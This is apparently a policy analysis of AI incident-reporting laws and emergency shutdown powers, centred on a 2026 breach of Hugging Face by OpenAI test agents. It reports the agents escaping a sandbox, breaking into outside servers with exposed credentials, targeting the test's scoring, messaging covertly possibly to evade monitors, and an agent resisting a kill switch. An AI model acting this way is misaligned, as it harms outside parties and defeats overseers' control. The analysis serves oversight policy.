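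Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": harm from a catastrophic risk, tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A single injury is therefore enough if a loss of control caused it. Losses from stolen data and damaged computers, the kind of harm rogue agents caused in the hacking incidents of 2026, must reach $1 billion to count.

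New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They differ from California's law mainly in how sure a developer must be before it has to report an incident. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while in California it must report once it discovers one.

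The fifth text is a draft federal bill that Anthropic supports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes thresholds close to California's, but applied to predicted harm. The government could block a model's release if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

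| Text | People | Damage | What counts without any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 10 deaths | $100 million, economic | Interference with shutdown, concealment, loss of control |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or one injury after a loss of control | More than $1 billion, property | Deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
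| Anthropic-backed draft | Risk to more than 50 | Risk of $1 billion | The risk itself |

California and New York both considered wider definitions of a reportable incident and dropped them. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to disclose any "safety incident". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains that this included events that only demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to match California's language. Her own proposal would have required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators secured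 the "reasonable belief" standard instead, but the law no longer covers near misses.

### The Hugging Face breach

Seven months later, in July 2026, a near miss happened while OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the tendency of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, to refuse such work so that the test would measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test, and broke into the company's systems to get it.

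Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes intruders moving through several internal computer clusters over a weekend, which must have been 11 and 12 July. The security team detected them early the following week. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It removed the intruders, reported the attack to law enforcement, and used AI to reconstruct what happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose model it used.

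On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent framework. OpenAI named its own models the next day, five days after the first disclosure. At most ten days passed between the start of that weekend and OpenAI's announcement, so the figure of nearly two weeks from Sanders's office can be right only if it counts from an earlier moment, such as when the agents first left the test environment. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reports.

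OpenAI added on 28 July that it had never intended to release the prototype and had deactivated it. It also said that during the same incident the models had entered four accounts on four other services, using publicly exposed credentials. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, reported in late August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored, and less on stealing the answers.

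Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July. The announcement Lieu's office posted that day, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach. But the copy on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI did. The breach may explain when the sponsors introduced the bill, but they had probably written most of it without the breach in mind.

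### Which definitions the breach meets

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act: 10 deaths or $100 million | No | Nobody died, and the known damage was limited |
| Kill Switch Act: interference with a shutdown | No sign of it | Neither company's account mentions a shutdown instruction that the agents resisted |
| Kill Switch Act: concealment from a monitor | Possibly | The agents communicated covertly, but it is unclear whether they were hiding from a monitor |
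| Kill Switch Act: loss of control | Probably, unless the exclusion for testing applies | OpenAI did not intend an attack on another company |
| State laws: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | No | The harm was far smaller |
| State laws: loss of control with an injury | No | Nobody was hurt |
| State laws: deception of the developer | Doubtful | It requires deception aimed at OpenAI's controls and a materially greater catastrophic risk |
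| New York's original "safety incident" | Probably | The breach showed that agents could attack outsiders without anyone intending it |
| Anthropic-backed draft | Arguable | Somebody would have to forecast $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties |

The only definition that the breach probably meets without further dispute is one that New York has repealed. California's law was already in force, but on the published facts it required OpenAI to report the breach only if the deception clause applied. Tom's Hardware describes agents that left one another messages on defunct web pages and old wikis. If the agents did this to evade OpenAI's monitoring, the clause might apply, but OpenAI could still deny that the episode had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

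ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue called for $100 million of computing to build cyber defences. That figure could be confused with the Kill Switch Act's damage threshold, which is also $100 million, but he was describing the response he wanted, not what the breach had cost.

Another federal bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a risk would have been hard to show on 21 July, because Hugging Face had already expelled the agents. It would have been easier to show on 11 July, but nobody in government knew about the agents then.

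### "Structured testing"

The Kill Switch Act covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill repeats this exclusion in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. It defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions, and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. It does not define structured testing.

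There is a good argument that the breach would count anyway. The agents had left the environment OpenAI controlled and broken into the real servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test. Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific term beside it, so "other structured testing" would also mean controlled testing. The purpose of the exclusion supports this reading. It exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour safely without notifying the government every time they succeed, and that reason no longer applies when a test harms an outsider. If the exclusion still applied, a company could run its most dangerous models as part of an evaluation and never have a covered incident.

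OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the exclusion covers an activity rather than a place, and that the evaluation was still going on when the agents broke in. They could also point out that a controlled environment is one of three requirements that turn structured testing into red-teaming. That requirement would be redundant if all structured testing had to be controlled, so the exclusion must also cover some testing that is not controlled. Judges are also reluctant to uphold heavy penalties under wording that gave no fair warning, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

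The lawyers could add that the agents never pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI had told them to find ways of attacking systems and to solve the test's problems, and its account describes them as "hyperfocused" on a solution. On that view, OpenAI set the goal and the agents chose only the method. But most of the bill's examples of lost control, such as a system that alters its safety restrictions, concern methods. METR's finding also weakens the defence, because nobody had asked the agents to investigate the scoring.

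The first reading is better, mainly because the second would exempt accidents with the most capable models when developers know least about them. A court could still choose the second. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, concluded that the breach would not necessarily have activated the law, and Broadband Breakfast lists the question among those still open in late November. This doubt is a problem for an emergency power, because an official who wants to act within hours would have to resolve it first. The homeland security secretary could not easily settle it in advance either, because the bill instructs the secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year, but not the definition of "covered incident".

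Congress could remove most of the doubt with a short amendment. California's exception is narrower, since it covers only deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. Copying that wording might not be enough, because OpenAI did design its evaluation to elicit hacking. A safer amendment would end the exclusion as soon as a system affects any computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

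### Last year's revenue

The bill also applies only to certain AI systems and companies. "Covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A "covered entity" must operate such technology, offer it to third parties through an interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

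A new model cannot meet the revenue test by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in 2025 because OpenAI had not yet released it. A model that went on sale in January 2027 could earn billions that year and still fail the test until January 2028. OpenAI replaced Sol with GPT-6 Astra within a few months, so a test applied to each model separately would exempt most models while they were the company's best. An unreleased prototype could not meet the test at any point, because it has no customers.

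Broadband Breakfast seems to read the test this way, since it describes covered systems as those a company offers to third parties, but the text allows a better reading. The revenue test decides whether a company is a covered entity, and the duties then extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which need not be the one that earned the revenue. OpenAI could qualify through an older model that sold well in 2025. The secretary could then act on Sol, and even on the prototype if its development had used enough computing power.

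Even under that reading, the bill would not cover newcomers. A company could raise several billion dollars, train a model as capable as Sol and lose control of it before having any paying customers. A company that only publishes its weights for others to download might also not be covered, because a download is arguably not an "interface" or "hosted service". The secretary could fix both gaps in the annual update, and the bill lists a model's capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available as factors to consider.

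California's SB 53 avoids the problem because its $500 million test counts all of a company's revenue and does not apply to incident reports. Any developer that has trained a frontier model, or started training one, must report critical safety incidents. OpenAI would clearly have counted as a developer, but the law's definition of an incident is too narrow to include the Hugging Face breach.

### Clear and late, or early and vague

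Officials can count deaths and damage, so a company cannot easily dismiss a threshold such as 10 deaths as a matter of interpretation. The count can still take a long time, because the cost of a cyberattack builds up over months and officials must decide what the model caused. Twenty attacks costing $60 million each would total $1.2 billion but would not meet the state threshold, which requires a single incident. The federal bill refers only to "conduct", so the secretary might be able to add them together.

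The greater problem is that the first event to meet the threshold may be the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*, where a smaller *a* means that very large incidents are less rare. If the threshold is *T*, the chance that the first incident to cross it also costs more than a catastrophic sum *C* is:

(*T*/*C*)^*a*

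Take $100 billion as the catastrophic sum. The values of *a* are invented.

| How rare large incidents are | Threshold of $100 million | Threshold of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the cost is ten times as rare (*a* = 1) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ten times the cost is about three times as rare (*a* = 0.5) | 3% | 10% |

Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to estimate *a*. If small accidents usually come first, a threshold of $100 million gives a good chance of a warning. If a model can go from harmless to disastrous in one step, lowering the threshold helps less, and legislators have more reason to respond to events that harm nobody.

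A near-miss threshold does this, but it is hard to word. The Kill Switch Act would cover the concealment of any "action" from a monitoring mechanism, however trivial the action. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and hid something from a monitor in one task out of a million, the company would have to report 10 incidents a day, or 3,650 a year. The bill excuses a trivial violation that the company corrects within 30 days, but that applies to a late report, and the event would still count as an incident. California's deception clause filters out minor cases by requiring a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the developer makes that judgement first and has an interest in concluding that the risk has not grown.

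Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", even under the parts of the act that deal with near misses. Anadolu's account suggests instead that the government could act when a system poses a risk of catastrophic harm. The phrase "credible risk" does appear elsewhere in the act, in a list of things to consider when writing rules about the controls that companies must maintain. If OpenAI had discovered that its agents were about to break into Hugging Face, and had done nothing, the secretary could not have issued an order until the agents caused a covered incident.

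### Reporting near misses

California is now trying to restore what it removed from SB 53. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November his panel of four experts published recommendations to expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The governor's announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If these incidents resembled the Hugging Face breach, SB 53 would require reports of very few of them.

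Legislators still have to turn the recommendations into a bill, and Congress might stop them. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since proposed keeping more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast noted on 26 November that she had not yet published bill text for this.

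One objection to wider triggers is their scope. In September Senator Rand Paul blocked a different kill switch bill, from Senator John Kennedy, arguing that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The Lieu bill's cost and revenue thresholds address most of this objection, but a company can qualify by operating a system that incorporates someone else's covered model, and a large seller of medical software might earn $500 million that way.

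Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that the bill could hold back innovation at large companies. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Reporting near misses addresses that concern better than SB 53 does, and it costs a company far less than the audits and legal liability in SB 1047.

A more serious objection is that a duty to report near misses could discourage companies from looking for them or reporting them honestly. A company that watches its agents closely will find more near misses than one that doesn't, so the duty burdens the careful company more. Reports can also become evidence against the company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the panel recommended wider reporting, and companies' lawyers would see the risk. SB 53 exempts incident reports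 from public records requests, but it lets the attorney general share them with other parts of government. American aviation regulators address the same problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA program. A near-miss law for AI would need similar protection, along with a duty to monitor, so that companies could not avoid reporting by not looking.

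Much of the difficulty comes from using one definition for different purposes. In the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident triggers both a report and the secretary's power to order a shutdown. Under the cut-off formula, a report requires much weaker evidence than a shutdown, because a mistaken report only creates some paperwork for the company. Yet the state laws set a very high threshold for reports, higher than the federal bill's threshold for shutdowns. The federal bill relies on the requirement that orders be proportionate to prevent overreaction.

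Separate definitions would work better. The one for reports could cover any case where a model gains unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control, even during a test. This is nearly as easy to check as a death toll, because the computer's owner can say whether anyone had permission, and it would have covered the Hugging Face breach before anyone had added up the damage. It would miss a model that copied its own weights or disabled a monitor inside the developer's network. For those cases a law would still need something like the Kill Switch Act's vaguer wording, and usually only the developer would be able to notice them.

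## Emergency powers to shut down an AI model

A company can report an incident promptly and still leave the model running. To stop the model against the company's wishes, an official needs the legal power to order a shutdown, and the company needs a working way to carry it out. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would switch off, or when.

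Of the main US and EU schemes for shutting down AI models in an emergency, only the European Commission's was in force in December 2026. The US government had halted two Anthropic models in June, but it used export controls, which Congress had not written for that purpose.

### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would give the power to the homeland security secretary, who would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before determining whether a covered incident had occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for this finding. The evidence would probably come from the company's incident report, from subpoenas, or from a victim such as Hugging Face.

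The secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill's examples are stopping inference (running a trained model to produce output), ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the model down. They don't include halting training. The wording might still allow it, but a secretary worried about the effects of further training would want clearer authority.

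The company must preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did, so a shutdown would not destroy the model. It must warn users and confirm that it has obeyed the order, and CISA must verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic work. The secretary must explain the order to Congress.

A company that objects can ask the secretary to reconsider or go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders. The bill does not specify how much weight judges should give the secretary's view. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges interpret statutes for themselves, so a company could argue again in court that its accident happened during "structured testing" and therefore did not count.

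A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the bill to apply, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion, which might prefer to pay. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and defying a court's injunction is much riskier than paying a fine.

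The bill has no clause on how an order ends. A company has 60 days to go to court, so a company that fixed the problem on day 70 would need the secretary to agree to lift the order. Aviation offers a better example. In March 2019 the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes, and lifted the order 20 months later, after approving specific changes to the aircraft. A shutdown order could name the fault and state what the company must show before it restarts the model. That would be harder with AI, because developers often cannot trace bad behaviour to a part they can replace.

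The bill was still in committee in late November. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's two attempts

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required that before developers started training a covered model, they be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to sue for an injunction.

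The duty then disappeared from California's plans for two years. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of SB 53 covered shutdown only as something for developers to disclose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

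The hacking incidents of 2026 changed Newsom's mind. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked state agencies whether the law could require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works. Their answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that developers prepare verified plans for containing a dangerous model and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

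The developer would have to respond first. According to CalMatters, the state could step in if a company refused to contain its system. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the state could also do so if the company were unable to contain it, and that the danger would have to be grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. The state's order would stay in force while the company appealed.

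Letting the company act first makes sense because its engineers know the system and control it. But a bill would have to define refusal. A company that replies "we are investigating" has not refused, and it could repeat that answer for a week. The law could set a deadline, in hours, after which failure to contain the model counts as refusal, whatever the company says.

The report also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Unlike a shutdown, this would let the model keep serving customers while the company limited its use in research.

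None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". The state also has no independent verifiers yet. The Secretary of State filed the act that creates a framework for them on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants.

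### Sending the decision to a judge

Under the federal draft that Anthropic supports, a court would decide whether to suspend an AI model. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each frontier developer and its models, and would report to the department any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* makes clear that the department could not suspend the model itself. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The draft bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.

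Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recalls that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the draft, officials would probably have to convince a judge before doing the same again. The rule could still be a good one, and it would equally protect any other developer that an administration disliked.

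CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act. The most important difference is probably that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary act without asking a court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft, from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. On 19 November Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this phrase, like California's "emergency", relies on officials' judgement and does not specify what evidence would be enough.

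Anthropic sent California a rather different proposal on 15 October, the day before Politico revealed the federal draft, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, 2026). Under the proposal, the state attorney general could ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's deployment, the developer's internal use of it, or its further development, once an independent evaluation had confirmed a risk of catastrophe. A state-managed fund would pay the evaluators, whereas the federal draft would let developers pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

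OpenAI's letter of 20 October focused on the company's own duties. Developers would have to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. This improves on a duty only to have such a mechanism, but the developer would still decide whether there was a threat.

### Europe's power over the market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert it to a risk. If the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

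A company that does not comply with the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, as much as 75 days of the maximum American fine. The company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

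The Commission may hold talks with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This gives the procedure a clearer ending than the American bill's.

The Commission's power is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than a laboratory accident. Withdrawing a model would remove it from the European market but leave it running elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

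Members of both houses of the UK Parliament have sought emergency AI powers through amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government's bill, introduced in November 2025, regulates large data centres and lets a minister direct regulated companies on national security grounds. A shutdown power built on this bill could apply to the data centre where a model runs. That would be useful in the UK because foreign companies develop most of the leading models, although a data centre's operator may not know which of its machines are running a particular model.

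| Scheme | Who finds that the trigger is met | Who gives the order | During an appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney general | State court | Court decides | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | The secretary | Order stays in force unless the court suspends it | In a House committee |
| California's report | State officials, if the company does not act | State officials | Order stays in force | Recommendations |
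| Anthropic-backed draft | Evaluator, then Commerce Department | Federal judge | Court decides | Draft |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | Decision stays in force unless the court suspends it | In force |

### Who should make the finding

A developer usually has the best evidence and can act within minutes, but it loses money by stopping its model and may not know what the model is doing. The second problem mattered more during the Hugging Face breach. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it did not know whose agents had attacked it, so a secretary who wanted to issue an order that day would not have known which company to send it to. Emergency powers therefore depend on developers monitoring their own agents.

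Auditors have the technical skill to interpret the evidence, but they depend on the companies for access and often for income. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The federal draft's ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings would not remove this pressure, because an auditor that earns the same fee for a good or a bad report still wants next year's contract. California's panel suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. Paying auditors from a state fund, as Anthropic proposed in California, would also help.

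Auditors who come only periodically may also be absent when something goes wrong. In his order, Newsom asked about placing them inside the companies to carry out periodic audits and evaluations, which would make their absence less likely. Even if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, a public authority should decide whether to stop it, because the decision affects other people's livelihoods and safety.

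Government agencies can compel companies to hand over records, can draw on secret intelligence, and answer to politicians. CISA knows a great deal about cyberattacks but has less reason to employ people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological virus.

Courts are the most independent of the four, but a judge cannot investigate and sees only the cases and evidence that others bring. Judges can still act quickly. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

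Whether several bodies should have to agree to an order depends on how drastic it is. Suppose that 5% of the models under review are dangerous, and that each body correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly judges 10% of the harmless ones to be dangerous. A body acting alone would miss a dangerous model in 0.5% of all cases and restrict a harmless one in 9.5%. If an evaluator, an agency and a judge all had to agree, and made their mistakes independently, they would miss a dangerous model in about 1.4% of cases and restrict a harmless one in 0.1%. The table below shows the cost of these errors, using the same invented figures as the earlier cut-off formula, with $100 billion for a miss.

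| Response | Average cost of errors if one body decides | Average cost if three bodies must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, costing $2 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| One-year halt, costing $50 billion | $5.3 billion | $1.4 billion |

A single body does better with the short delay, and three bodies do better with the long halt. The agency and the judge would rely heavily on the evaluator's report, so the three bodies' mistakes would not be independent. That brings the results for three bodies closer to those for one, but it doesn't reverse the conclusion.

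This is a good reason to combine the American proposals. An agency could order a suspension on its own finding, and the order would lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The first order would require less evidence than the extension.

Who should bear the burden of proof at the extension hearing is a harder question. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to have to show that risks stay within limits. Developers hold most of the evidence, and if the government had to prove everything, a developer could win by withholding its logs. But nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a developer that had to prove its model safe might never be able to restart it. It would be fairer to make the government prove that the incident happened and the developer prove that it has fixed the cause. If the developer refused to hand over records, the judge could assume that they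 supported the government.

### When the authority stays silent

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's AI model keeps running until the secretary makes a finding. Once the secretary has issued an order, the company can request reconsideration, but if the secretary does not answer in time, the request fails and the order stands.

The Anthropic-backed draft has more points at which inaction would leave a dangerous model running. The evaluator might miss the risk, the Commerce Department might decide not to go to court, or the judge might refuse its request. Inaction by the department would be the most serious because the draft prevents any other federal agency from acting in its place. An administration that was friendly to a company, or worried about the stock market, could protect the company's model by doing nothing, without having to announce an override or defend one in public.

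The law could reduce this risk by letting someone else apply to the court if the department has not done so within a few days of an evaluator's warning. The applicant could be the evaluator or, as in Anthropic's proposal to California, a state attorney general. The draft already sets a deadline for the evaluator's report, so adding one for the department would be a small change.

Companies can also stay silent. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted by iXBT, thinks independent overseers should examine a developer's inaction as well as the measures it takes. They would need records of the warnings the developer received and when it responded, because a developer that did nothing has no measures to inspect.

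### Measures short of a full shutdown

OpenAI told California that it preferred the term "emergency shutdown mechanisms" to "switch" because no single button works for every AI system. Anthropic uses the term "circuit breaker" for a device that could cut off a single agent, customer or deployment, or a whole model. The companies have an interest in narrow measures, but they are right that a full shutdown is often the wrong response. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Switching off GPT-5.6 Sol for its customers would not have stopped them, but cutting the test environment's network connection might have.

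The Kill Switch Act instructs the secretary to consider a range of measures when writing rules on what companies must be able to do. Combined with the companies' suggestions, they form a scale:

| Measure | Works well against | Works badly against |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | A single criminal customer | A fault in the model that anyone can exploit |
| Throttling (slowing the model or limiting its computing power) | Agents attacking many targets | Dangerous advice that fits in one answer |
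| Disabling one ability or tool | A known misuse, such as writing malware | A model that finds another way to do the same thing |
| Returning to an earlier version | A fault introduced by an update | A fault that the earlier version shares |
| Suspending the whole service | A dangerous ability open to all users | Copies outside the company's control |
| Halting internal use and training | Loss of control inside the laboratory | Harm from a model already on sale |

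Throttling is underrated because it sounds like a half-measure. The agents spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems before staff noticed them. At a tenth of the speed, the same work would have taken about three weeks, and staff would probably have caught the agents with most of it undone. But throttling does little against a terrorist who needs only one correct set of instructions, since getting it in two minutes instead of ten seconds makes no difference.

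Disabling a single ability is imprecise because a model does not store its knowledge of a subject, such as chemistry, in a separate part that engineers can remove. Companies usually add filters that block certain requests and answers, train the model to refuse, or take away a tool such as web access. Removing the tool is the most reliable of these, since a model without a network connection cannot attack a website even if it knows how.

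Shutdown measures also need to work in an emergency. Bureau of AI advises companies that use AI to write down how they can disable each important system, how long this takes, who may do it and what else stops working, and then to rehearse the shutdown. Developers have more reason to rehearse than these companies do, and California's panel wants them to demonstrate to the state that they can shut their models down. A full rehearsal on a popular model would cut off its users. A developer could rehearse on one region or group of customers at a time, though this would not show how well the parts of a full shutdown work together.

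### What a shutdown cannot reach

A popular model runs in many places at once. The developer may use its own data centres, rent machines from cloud companies, and let those companies sell access to the model. Each operator has to carry out a shutdown order. Suppose a model runs at 200 sites and each has an independent 99% chance of stopping it promptly. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two sites will still be running it.

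How much it matters if a shutdown misses some copies of a model depends on the reason for the order. If ordinary users can get weapons advice from the model, closing 99% of the sites running it removes most of the danger. If the model is copying itself and trying to evade control, one surviving copy may be enough for the danger to continue. OpenAI wants the law to divide duties among developers, computing providers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls. According to Al Bayan, California's report would have developers plan with cloud providers. SB 1047 had already proposed duties for cloud providers in 2024.

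Published weights are the hardest limit on shutdown powers, because anyone with suitable machines can keep a copy of the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's letter acknowledged that a developer can't always switch off such copies, and California's report says that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. An order could still remove the model from the main download sites and large cloud platforms, where many people would otherwise use it. That might be worth doing after an accident, but it would not stop a determined attacker. A government can reliably stop all copies of an open model only before its release, and this requires a rule about testing and approval, which an emergency power cannot replace. Stolen weights pose the same problem for models that the developer meant to keep private.

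A model may also interfere with its own shutdown. An OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes before somebody stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. An instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it, but cutting the agent's network access, credentials or power works even if it disobeys, provided it cannot reach those controls. California's panel wants independent experts to test regularly whether advanced models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. A good result is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests, so physical and network controls deserve more trust than a record of obedience.

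A shutdown would also disrupt services that depend on the model. A hospital might use it to sort urgent messages, and a sudden shutdown would leave staff with no replacement. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify users after it receives an order and asks the secretary to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The act also mentions moving a service to a backup system or an earlier version, which works only if the customer has already tested the backup. The more customers a model has, the more disruption a shutdown causes and the more reluctant officials will be to order one, so requiring backups for essential services would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

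### Objections to kill switches

Some critics fear that a kill switch would give attackers a new target. A criminal or hostile state that gained control of it could shut down hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on the model. This danger exists without any new law, because developers can already switch off their own services. The Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company, and the secretary would send it a legal order. An attacker would have to break into the company or deceive its staff with a forged order. The company could guard against forgery by confirming every order through a separate channel and requiring two people to carry it out. A remote control in a government office would be much more dangerous, because one break-in could affect every developer. Outside testers would add some risk, since they would learn how the mechanism works.

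Political abuse is a more serious worry. A president could use a shutdown power against a company that had criticised the government, and the broad parts of the Kill Switch Act would make this easier. For example, the act's concealment clause would probably let officials find an incident at any large developer. The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration in 2026 shows that companies have reason to worry, whatever the merits of the June restrictions.

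The bill requires proportionality and a report to Congress, and it provides a right to go to court, but these safeguards would help only after the model was off. Because the bill sets no expiry date for orders, a poorly justified order could do most of its damage before a court ruled on it. An automatic expiry date and a published explanation would limit this damage better. Narrower definitions would also help, though they may not cover an emergency that lawmakers did not foresee.

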